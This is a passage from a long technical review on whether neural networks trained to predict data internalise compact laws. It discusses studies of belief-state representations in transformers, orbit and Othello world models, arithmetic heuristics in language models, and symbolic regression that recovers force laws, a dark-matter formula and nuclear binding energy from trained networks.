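
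They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions, this time on a network that the earlier account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have shown it to be wrong.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

The networks so far were given tasks with one correct answer for every input. Prediction is usually less certain, and theory suggests that a good predictor should then track what its observations imply about their source. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using sources whose workings they knew.

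Their main source has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols can keep a running estimate of the hidden state. If η is the list of probabilities for the three states, and T(x) is the table of probabilities for emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, the estimate after seeing x is

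η′ = η·T(x) / (the sum of the entries of η·T(x)).

The observer starts by giving each state a probability of one-third. With the probabilities that Shai and colleagues used, seeing an A changes the estimates to 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. If a B follows, they become about 36%, 59% and 5%. If we plot the estimates for every possible sequence as points in a triangle, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

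The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol, without giving it the hidden states or the estimates. They then recorded the 64 internal numbers in its last layer for every possible input, and used linear regression to fit weighted sums of those numbers to the ideal observer's estimates. The regression reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

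A regression with 64 inputs can find meaningless patterns, so the researchers ran three controls. They repeated the fit on copies of the network saved during training, and the match improved gradually as the network learned. They fitted the sums on only 20% of the data, and the sums worked about as well on the other 80%. Finally, they shuffled which estimate went with which sequence. This kept the fractal, but the fit then put every point near the centre of the triangle. These controls are good evidence that the estimates are in the network and that training put them there.

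A second experiment used the two-coin source. A transformer can predict this source's next symbol without encoding the full causal state at each step, but the trained network encoded the estimates anyway, though only across all its layers combined. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the ideal estimates (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). Combining the layers gives the regression more input variables, so this result calls for slightly more caution than the first.

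Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same problem perfectly without representing the estimates as weighted sums. The representation they found therefore comes from training and is not required for accuracy. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the estimates, so the experiment supports reading 3 but not reading 4.

Later work partly filled this gap. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Paul Riechers, Daniel Filan and Adam Shai found that attention in small transformers computes such estimates using a modified form of the update that it can do in parallel. That year Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai also reported that networks can learn compact descriptions, resembling quantum systems, of sources that no finite-state hidden Markov process can reproduce. A network's simplest description of its data may therefore be one that scientists would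 not think to look for.

### Conditions that real problems lack

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer before they examined the network. Shai and colleagues needed the ideal estimates to fit their regression, and researchers studying modular addition could draw on two centuries of mathematics about waves and remainders. Even so, it took years to find the right coordinates for multiplication. A biologist hoping to learn something new from a network has no comparable set of known variables to try.

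The data were also unusually clean. The arithmetic had no errors, exceptions or rare cases, and the random sources followed fixed probabilities exactly. Memorizing examples therefore helped little on new inputs, unlike in Feldman's long-tailed datasets, so held-out accuracy depended on finding the rule. The researchers could also run each network on every possible input, which is impossible for a model that reads protein sequences or weather maps.

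The third difference is size. The modular addition network had only one layer and 512 hidden units, yet Nanda and colleagues say the analysis required a lot of manual work. Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief estimate for a realistic board game or for ordinary language would have more dimensions than the network's internal state. A network would therefore have to compress such an estimate, and these small experiments cannot show what it would discard.

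## Accurate predictors that did not learn the expected law

Predicting planetary orbits is closer to a real scientific problem than clock arithmetic is, because a network has to work from positions recorded over time, as Kepler did. Researchers still know the underlying law, but a network can predict the positions well without it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict planets' positions and then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's explanation of their motion.

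### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and used the bin numbers as tokens. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

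The transformer accurately predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems. Its one-step predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for. A planet moves so little in one step that repeating its last position would already account for about 99.8% of the variation around the orbit's average. But 100 steps ahead, repeating the last position accounts for only about 71%, and the transformer still accounted for more than 99.9%.

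### How the inductive bias probe works

A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it favours when more than one fits the data. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned how planets move should favour functions of the planets' true state. They test this by fine-tuning the network on small new tasks and examining its predictions for inputs that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

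Their simplest example is a walker on a row of five squares, who can step left, step right or stay put. From square 1, the moves "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to square 2. After training a network to predict legal moves, they apply the probe as follows:

1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples, each of which pairs a sequence of moves with the label of the square it leads to.
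3. Have the copy label other sequences.
4. Repeat this 100 times, with new labels and a fresh copy each time.

If the network relies on the walker's position, its copies will give the same label to sequences that end on the same square, and often different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Vafa and colleagues score these two properties separately, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Both scores matter, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

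A transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both always chose legal moves, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference. The transformer may have done worse because, unlike the LSTM, it does not have to carry the position forward.

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks were to predict random weighted sums of these quantities. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Part of this failure was unavoidable, because it is almost impossible to infer a light planet's mass from its path. But Vafa and colleagues got nearly the same result with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be inferred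 from the paths.

### Five wrong laws of gravitation

They also tested a more familiar quantity, the gravitational force

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at a distance r. They fine-tuned the transformer on the orbits of our own eight planets, with the true force given at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, and many of the forces pointed in the wrong direction.

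In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems plus two true values from each of 1,000 others. Since the masses stay the same within a system, the network then only had to work out how the force changes with distance. The researchers used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fitted each of five random samples of its predictions. They got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and none was close to Newton's.

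For comparison, they gave the true state to a simple model that predicts from the two most similar stored examples. Symbolic regression on this model's predictions found Newton's law all five times. A nearest-neighbour model like this contains no law of gravitation, so a model can pass the test without one. This makes the test fairly easy and the transformer's failure more serious. It also means that passing would not have shown that the transformer had learned the law.

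Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This conclusion is too strong, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test systems. It is more likely that the predictions followed no short formula and the search fitted different chance patterns in each sample.

They also gave three 2025 language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without saying what the values represented. The models mostly failed to fill in the rest. These models can easily state Newton's law, so a system can fail this kind of test even if it has the law in some other form.

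Some data are consistent with more than one law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a planet on a circular orbit. An inverse-square force and a force proportional to distance can produce the same circle at the same speed, so no recording of that orbit, however long, could distinguish them. Releasing the planet from rest at twice the distance would, because its initial acceleration would be a quarter of its value on the circle under the inverse-square law and twice that value under the other. This ambiguity does not explain the transformer's failure, because its training data included ellipses of many shapes, along which the distance varies.

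### Kepler's model instead of Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure partly to splitting the coordinates into bins. The network began with 7,000 unrelated codes for each coordinate, so it had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers in its code, using the network that Vafa's team had released. The best sum reached an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space can't compute distances, and so can't compute forces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network predicts positions much more precisely than the map would allow. It must represent positions in some less direct form, which Liu and colleagues accept is possible.

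They replaced the bins with the coordinates themselves. This let small errors build up when the network made long forecasts from its own predictions, so they added random noise to the past positions during training to make it more robust. With the best settings for each method, coordinates gave lower errors than bins for every dataset size they tried.

They used simpler orbits than Vafa's team had, with a single star mass and a single time step. Then they varied the number of past positions available to the network and used linear regression to read two sets of quantities from its internal states. One set described the force, and the other described the ellipse. The R² values were:

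| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A little mechanics explains the first row. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a is its acceleration, then over a short time step Δt

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a·(Δt)².

The terms 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. A network given only two positions must compute something close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The force is then roughly a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its correct output, so finding it inside an accurate network is not very surprising. Given 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it, which averages out errors in individual points.

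The network with 100 positions made the better long-range predictions. It also had a parsimonious model available, an ellipse with the star at one focus. Three numbers give the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and a fourth gives the planet's place on it. Newton's description also needs four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. This result supports the 2021 claim as worded, since an ellipse is "some sort of parsimonious model". But it counts against the hope that greater accuracy leads to deeper laws, because the more accurate network was the Keplerian one.

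Kepler's model is still an improvement over curve fitting. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits Kepler with greater understanding than someone who fits separate curves to a planet's observed angles, because he could derive those angles from an ellipse around the Sun. Newton's law is more accurate than Kepler's model when planets disturb one another. The simulated planets did not disturb one another, so training for accuracy did not favor Newton's law.

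As in the experiments on hidden sources, Liu and colleagues only read out quantities they already knew, so their results support reading 3 but not reading 4. Still, their method assumes much less than earlier graph networks that recovered the law of gravitation with Newton's laws of motion built in.

### Adding a conserved quantity

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins and trained a transformer of about the same size to predict each planet's angular momentum as well as its position. Angular momentum depends on mass, position and velocity, and stays constant along an orbit. The network did not use its angular momentum predictions when forecasting, so any improvement had to come from changes in how it predicted positions. Its average squared error over 128 future positions fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (an astronomical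 unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

The error fell in all three pairs of training runs and in all five pairs of a larger comparison, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the ordinary network's results varied widely between runs. When both networks also received the velocities and masses, the average error fell only from 0.23 to 0.14, and only three of five pairs improved. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the extra information in the angular momentum labels. Christou and colleagues also trained on 100,000 systems, a hundredth of the number in the original study, and extra guidance probably helps more when data are scarce.

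Another comparison used a network with the distances and relative motions of the bodies built in. This reduced the position error by about 69%, but the predicted orbits conserved angular momentum less well than before, drifting further from its starting value.

### Whether the test damages the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the inductive bias probe can destroy what a network has learned, because it fine-tunes the network. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and fitted a single weighted sum of the numbers in a late layer to the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a weighted sum of the raw inputs. After they fine-tuned the network as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation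 fell to 0.05. The network's encoding of speed and distance also weakened, but its encoding of mass did not.

Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every example had a star of the same mass. This explains the inaccurate force predictions for our own solar system well, but it explains the five wrong formulas less well, since Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with varied stars.

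The unchanged network did not contain a clean version of Newton's law either. Its force readings were off by about 25% on average, and symbolic regression on them gave 1/r² plus an extra term that depended on the distance and the star's mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues examined networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. Energy readings from the best unchanged network had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the answer during the test.

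Both teams may be right about the orbits. A person can compute the approximate force from the unchanged network, as reading 3 requires, but the network does not rely on that force when learning a new task from a few examples. The readout matters more to a physicist who wants to extract the force, while Vafa's result matters more to one who wants to build a new predictor on top of the network.

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) tested whether changing such a variable affects the predictions. Bao trained three copies of DreamerV3, a network that predicts video, on clips of a frictionless pendulum, whose energy stays constant. He then searched their internal states for a quantity that hardly varied within a clip but varied a lot between clips. Without using the true energy, the search found a quantity in each network whose correlation with energy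 was about 0.97. Untrained networks gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91, so a high correlation is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence is that the search found nothing similar in networks trained on a pendulum that gradually loses energy.

When the networks predicted many frames ahead without new video, the quantity drifted. Bao pushed it back towards its starting value at each step, which reduced the prediction error by 2.9% to 3.5%. Random constraints of the same form usually made the predictions much worse. These results are some evidence for reading 4, but the effect was small, and in one of the three networks 3 of the 20 random constraints worked better than Bao's correction.

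### Othello

In the board game Othello, players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs they trap. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves had encoded the state of the board. When they edited the encoded board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The same year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that weighted sums were enough to read the board if each disc was recorded as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. These results support readings 3 and 4.

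Vafa and colleagues report less favourable results. Their transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but on the inductive bias probe it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to play legal moves had made the network less sensitive to differences between boards. The test covered only a small part of the game, because all its positions came from different orderings of the same ten opening moves.

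Their other results suggest that training did teach the network something useful about the board. They fine-tuned it to judge whether black or white had more discs, and it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. The figures were 96.5% and 85.5% for judging whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on such tasks, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores gives negative values, so networks with better combined scores tended to do worse. This casts doubt on whether the probe measures how useful a network's knowledge of the board is.

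Vafa and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the low scores. Different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves, and a transformer that predicts only the next move can merge such boards without predicting any worse, as with the two-coin source. The transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for boards with the same ones. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the outputs often had some squares wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves.

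In a 2024 online analysis, Adam Karvonen and others argued that the network works out the squares with many separate rules of thumb, each covering a limited set of situations. This would explain how the board can be read from the network even though the network has no compact set of rules. However, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard reported in 2025 that seven different language models trained on Othello had learned very similar features of the board. Both findings could be correct, since networks can represent the board in similar ways and still use many special cases to work it out.

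### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa had studied a similar problem in 2024 with Justin Chen, Jon Kleinberg and others. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers nearly always proposed legal turns and could find routes between places that had not been paired in training. A compact model for this task would be a street map.

The researchers' tests resemble the definition of a causal state. A network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same junction and have the same destination. If the routes lead to different junctions, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The networks often failed these tests. The map that the researchers reconstructed from a network's routes contained many streets that don't exist, including some that would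 have to pass over other streets.

Because of these errors, networks trained on efficient routes failed on many journeys when the researchers forced detours at just 1% of turns. A network trained on random journeys did much better, probably because its training included places that no efficient route would visit. The failures depended on the training data as well as the design of the network. They also show that held-out accuracy can be misleading. The held-out journeys were as efficient as those in training, so they rarely exposed the mistakes in the map.

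In 2025 Jayden Teoh and colleagues proposed training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The extra task encourages the transformer to keep a compact summary of the past.

### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

The small networks that learned modular addition used one method for every pair of numbers. Large language models seem instead to combine many simple rules, each of which applies only to some sums. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin, Anja Reusch, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov traced how several of these models answer short sums. They found that a small share of the units did most of the computation. Each of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made the answers that fit it more likely. For 47 + 38, some units might raise the probability of answers between 80 and 90, and others the probability of answers that end in 5. Together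 they would raise the probability of 85 the most, although no single unit identifies it. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled the units for a particular pattern, the models got worse mainly at sums that contained it.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark offered a different account in 2025. They found that three medium-sized language models place numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines several circles with a straight line, and argued that the models add by rotating around it, much as in the clock method. Their account did not explain everything the models did. Anthropic's researchers reported the same year that Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths for addition, one of which estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit.

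These accounts overlap. A unit that favours answers ending in 5 repeats its response every ten numbers, so it can also be part of a circle with ten steps. Researchers could describe the same units as a list of rules of thumb or as a few rotations, and the rotations would be the simpler description if they predicted the models' mistakes equally well. Neither description matches the column method taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length.

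### The same picture from different networks

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared small networks that produce the same picture. This ruled out insufficient accuracy, which could be argued to explain all the earlier cases. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked and the site bred variations of the networks behind them. The researchers trained the others in the ordinary way to reproduce those images almost exactly.

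Changing a single weight in the network that visitors had bred to draw a skull could open or close the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. Changing a weight in the network trained to draw the same skull usually distorted the picture in ways that matched no part of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation "fractured" because it handles related parts separately, and "entangled" because it mixes up unrelated parts.

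This is a clear counterexample to step 4 of the 2021 argument. One compact, well-organised network produces the picture, and the trained network matches its output at almost every point but is organised quite differently. Testing the trained network's accuracy on more points of the same picture would not reveal this difference.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary training, however. The trained network learned one fixed picture, so its training did not encourage it to represent the mouth separately. The Picbreeder network descended from many earlier networks that drew other pictures, and visitors may have favoured networks whose variations looked sensible. Training a network on thousands of faces with open and closed mouths would encourage it much more strongly to represent the mouth separately from the rest of the face. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured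 in the same way, but their experiments cover only these small image networks.

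## Turning trained networks into equations and smaller models

Ordinary training may leave a network's parts tangled together, but engineers can design the network to keep them separate. They can then try to replace each part with something a scientist can read, such as a formula. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish this approach, interpretability by design, from methods that analyse a finished model. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that any model with predictive value must be at least partly interpretable or explainable. This is close to the 2021 claim.

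Researchers have used both approaches to obtain formulas for forces, dark matter and atomic nuclei, and to obtain very small networks that predict how neurons respond and what animals choose. A success supports the 2021 claim only if the network learned the simple form in training, rather than having it built into its design. It also matters whether fitting a formula directly to the data would have given the same result, and whether the result held up under new conditions.

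### Forces inside a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, simulated groups of four or eight particles that attract or repel one another under known laws. They trained a graph network, a design for sets of interacting objects, to predict each particle's acceleration. The method has five steps:

1. For each pair of particles, a small network computes a list of numbers, the message from one particle to the other.
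2. The graph network adds up the messages that each particle receives.
3. A second small network turns this sum, together with the particle's own properties, into an acceleration.
4. After training, symbolic regression looks for a short formula that reproduces the outputs of each small network.
5. The researchers put the formulas in place of the small networks and refit the constants to the data.

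The design resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which one adds the forces on a body and divides by its mass. But nothing in the training required the network's messages to be forces. Cranmer and colleagues trained four versions that limited the messages in different ways, and tested them on four laws in two and three dimensions. The R² column shows how closely the two or three message numbers that varied most matched the true force.

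| Version | Limit on the messages | R² with the force | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None (100 numbers) | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | Only 2 or 3 numbers | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| L₁ | Penalty on large numbers | 0.00 to 1.00 | 6 of 8 |
| KL | Added noise and a penalty on information | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The standard network predicted about as well as the one with the bottleneck, so accuracy alone did not produce messages that looked like forces. For electric charges in three dimensions, the L₁ network had the smallest errors, yet the R² between its messages and the force was 0.002.

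Cranmer and colleagues explain why the bottleneck works. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass for simplicity. The second small network, φ, must then turn a message e₁ into the force f₁, a message e₂ into f₂, and the sum e₁ + e₂ into f₁ + f₂. So φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂), which means that φ can only take weighted sums of the message numbers. If a message has exactly as many numbers as a force, one can undo those weighted sums, so the messages must be the forces, perhaps rotated or stretched.

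By the same argument, the standard network's low R² does not prove that the network lacks the force. In a perfect network with 100 message numbers, φ would still turn any single message into a force, so a researcher could compute the force from all 100 numbers even if the most variable ones did not show it. The bottleneck makes the force easy to find. In every version, the design assumed that particles interact in pairs and that their effects add up, and the network learned how the effect depends on mass and distance.

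To find the formulas, the researchers used a program called eureqa, which repeatedly varies its best candidates at random and keeps those that fit well. It gives the best formula at each level of complexity, which is roughly a count of the symbols. For an attraction that falls off as 1/r in two dimensions, the candidates included:

| Complexity | Formula for the message | Average error |
|---|---|---|
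| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.2 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.9 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.5 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 |

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles, r is the total distance and m₂ is the other particle's mass. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula at which the logarithm of the error falls most for each added symbol. This formula has complexity 16 and cuts the error more than fivefold, while the next one hardly improves on it. It is also the correct law, because a force of strength 1/r has components proportional to Δx/r² and Δy/r². The formula mixes these components because the message is a rotated version of the force. The receiving particle's own mass is missing because it cancels when one converts force into acceleration.

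The search can also miss a law. For a KL network trained on springs in three dimensions, eureqa returned 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which does not contain the distance r. When the researchers used PySR, a free search program from the same group, they counted this case as a success. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a network contains no formula.

Cranmer and colleagues also ran eureqa directly on the positions and masses of six particles, and it found only meaningless formulas. They argue that the network makes the search manageable by splitting the problem in two. If each half requires a search through a billion formulas, searching for both at once means trying 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching separately means trying two billion formulas. The direct search was at a disadvantage, though, because it had no information that forces act in pairs and add up. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference,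 published reviews with their paper, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). One reviewer expected earlier methods to handle the Newtonian examples and asked for a comparison with one such method. Another objected that the method extracts natural laws from graph networks, not symbolic models from deep learning in general.

### A formula for dark matter

The same paper tried the method on a problem with no known answer. Dark matter, the invisible material that makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, gathers in clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues took 215,854 halos from a simulation and trained a graph network with the L₁ penalty to predict the excess density δ around each one from its own properties and those of its neighbours. Only one of the 100 message numbers varied noticeably, so the network was adding up a single number per neighbour.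 Symbolic regression then gave

δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M), with e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇),

where M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of neighbour j, and the researchers fitted the constants C₁ to C₇. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. A second formula, which used the halos' speeds instead of their masses, had an error of 0.120. It could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly.

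Cranmer and colleagues say that the formula makes physical sense because nearer halos have more influence. But the fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, so the influence drops sharply around a certain distance. A neighbour at that distance has half its full weight, one 10% closer has about 90%, and one 10% further away has about 13%. The hand-designed formula also adds up the mass within a fixed radius, so the new formula refines a familiar idea.

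It did pass a test under new conditions. The researchers removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and recovered a formula of the same form. The average errors were:

| | Halos used in training | Dense halos left out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

This is good evidence that the formula extrapolates better than the network it came from. Cranmer and colleagues do not report how the hand-designed formula did on the dense halos, so simple formulas in general may have this advantage. As with multiplication and the random forest, the formula describes the world better than it describes the network, although here the network led researchers to the formula.

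### The solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They took positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from NASA's Horizons service, trained on 30 years of data starting in 1980 and kept the next three years for validation. NASA computes these positions from gravitational equations fitted to telescope and spacecraft measurements, so the data already followed the law that the method was supposed to find, although Lemos and colleagues describe the data as real observations.

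The network also had a lot of physics built in:

- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass (Newton's second law).
- Two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other (Newton's third law).
- Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up.
- Only relative positions matter, and random rotations of the training data taught the network that no direction is special.

This left the network to learn how the force depends on distance and mass, along with one adjustable number per body that served as its mass. Its predicted accelerations were typically off by about 4%, and its predicted orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. PySR then tried more than 100 million formulas for the force, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law,

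F = −G·M₁·M₂·**r**/r³,

where **r** is the line from one body to the other. The network's masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula into the network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as good as those from Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

So the network contained a rough version of the law, and the search refined it by favoring simpler equations. The mass estimates had the largest errors for bodies that hardly affect others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons, and small moons like Phoebe. A body's acceleration does not depend on its own mass, so the data contain little information about these masses, however well the network fits.

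Lemos and colleagues say that the formula, unlike the network, could describe the motion of galaxies. That follows from what physicists already know about Newton's law, not from the paper's own test, which covered only three more years of motion in the same solar system.

### Fitting the data directly

Lemos and colleagues used a network first because they thought applying symbolic regression directly to the data would take orders of magnitude longer. This is plausible for 31 bodies with unknown masses if nobody has any idea what form the force takes. But someone who accepted all the built-in physics could also guess that the force varies as M₁·M₂/r^p and fit p and the masses together, so the network is most useful when nobody can make such a guess.

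With few variables, researchers can skip the trained predictor. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) applied an equation-finding program called AI Feynman to the orbit of Mars. One of the resulting formulas is very nearly

1/r = 0.664 + 0.0274·sin λ + 0.0555·cos λ,

where r is the planet's distance from the Sun and λ is its angle around the orbit. This is Kepler's ellipse. Its eccentricity, which measures how elongated it is, comes to √(0.0274² + 0.0555²)/0.664, or about 0.093, the accepted value for Mars.

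SINDy, another direct method, chooses a few terms from a list the researcher writes in advance. *SymTorch* (2026) points out that the answer can then only be a weighted sum of those terms, whereas PySR needs only a set of operations and a limit on complexity. The paper presents a tool that replaces part of a network with a PySR formula and continues training the rest to compensate for the formula's errors. The resulting model may be faster and more readable, but its final accuracy does not show that the original part computed the formula, because the remaining parts can learn whatever the formula leaves out.

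*Neural Symbollic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modelling* (2026) uses the network only to fit a smooth function to the data, then uses a separate regression to find the equation. The paper argues that this makes the search more stable and less sensitive to noise. As with the random forest, smoothing can help the search even if the network does not contain the equation.

### Atomic nuclei

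In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) built much less physics into their network. It received the numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N) in an atomic nucleus as arbitrary symbols, much as the modular addition networks received their inputs. It predicted up to ten properties of 3,363 nuclei, including their size and the energy needed to remove a proton or neutron. The most important property was the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart completely.

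Physicists have had a good approximate formula for the binding energy since 1935. It treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid with A = N + Z particles:

E = a_V·A − a_S·A^(2/3) − a_C·(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A·(N − Z)²/A + δ.

The first term is the energy from particles sticking together. The second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours. The third accounts for the repulsion between protons, and the fourth for the weaker binding when the numbers of protons and neutrons are unequal. The last term, δ, accounts for the tendency of protons to pair with protons and neutrons with neutrons. The formula leaves out the extra stability of nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 and 82. Physicists explain this stability with the shell model, in which the particles fill successive layers.

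Kitouni and colleagues examined the network's principal components, the directions in which its internal numbers vary most. The codes for successive values of Z and N lay in order along a helix, with even numbers separated from odd ones. In the last hidden layer, one component grew with the size of the nucleus, as the formula's first term does, and another alternated between even and odd numbers, as δ does. A third had a staircase pattern much like the shell model's correction for magic numbers.

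Since the inputs were arbitrary symbols, the network must have learned these patterns from the data. Networks with a clearer order and a clearer split between even and odd numbers also tended to predict held-out nuclei better. This is some of the best evidence for reading 3 on scientific data. The matches between components and known terms are less certain, because comparing many of each will turn up some resemblances by chance. The staircase is hard to dismiss as chance, but the researchers recognized it because they already knew the shell model.

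Some evidence also supports reading 4. When Kitouni and colleagues stretched the helix, the predictions shifted roughly as they would if the first term of the standard formula were larger. When they changed the helix's radius, the predictions changed in a way that resembled the fourth term. They illustrate this most clearly with a network trained on the formula's output, whose helix is cleaner than that of the network trained on measurements. In their conclusion, they claim to fully describe how the network predicts binding energy, but they concede in an appendix that the picture is not completely clear.

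The helix is also not necessary for accuracy. A network trained without weight decay had similar test performance but arranged the numbers along a continuous curve with no helix. The helix is therefore partly a result of the training method, although the order of the numbers seems to reflect nuclear physics.

The researchers then looked for formulas for two components of the last layer and combined them into a new formula for the binding energy:

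E = a₁(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5·sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + a₂·0.97^N + b.

Its typical error was about 4,600 keV (thousands of electronvolts, a unit of energy), compared with 8,000 keV for the standard formula on the same data. The researchers also fitted formulas with the same number of adjustable constants directly to the binding energies, and these did considerably worse. This suggests the network had split the problem into parts that were easier to describe.

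The new formula isn't a better theory, though. Physicists who fit the standard liquid-drop formula to measured binding energies usually report errors of around 3,000 keV, so the baseline of 8,000 keV looks weak. The new formula also has no obvious physical meaning and fails badly for light nuclei. For helium-4, it gives a binding energy of about −26,000 keV, which would mean the nucleus could not hold together. The measured value is about +28,000 keV, and the liquid-drop formula gives roughly +22,000 keV with typical textbook constants.

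Kitouni and colleagues tested the networks on held-out nuclei from the same collection. A harder test would use exotic nuclei like those in neutron stars, which laboratories cannot make. The team names such nuclei as a goal for this kind of work, because physicists could more easily trust a correction they understood there than a network's unexplained prediction.

### Compact models of visual neurons

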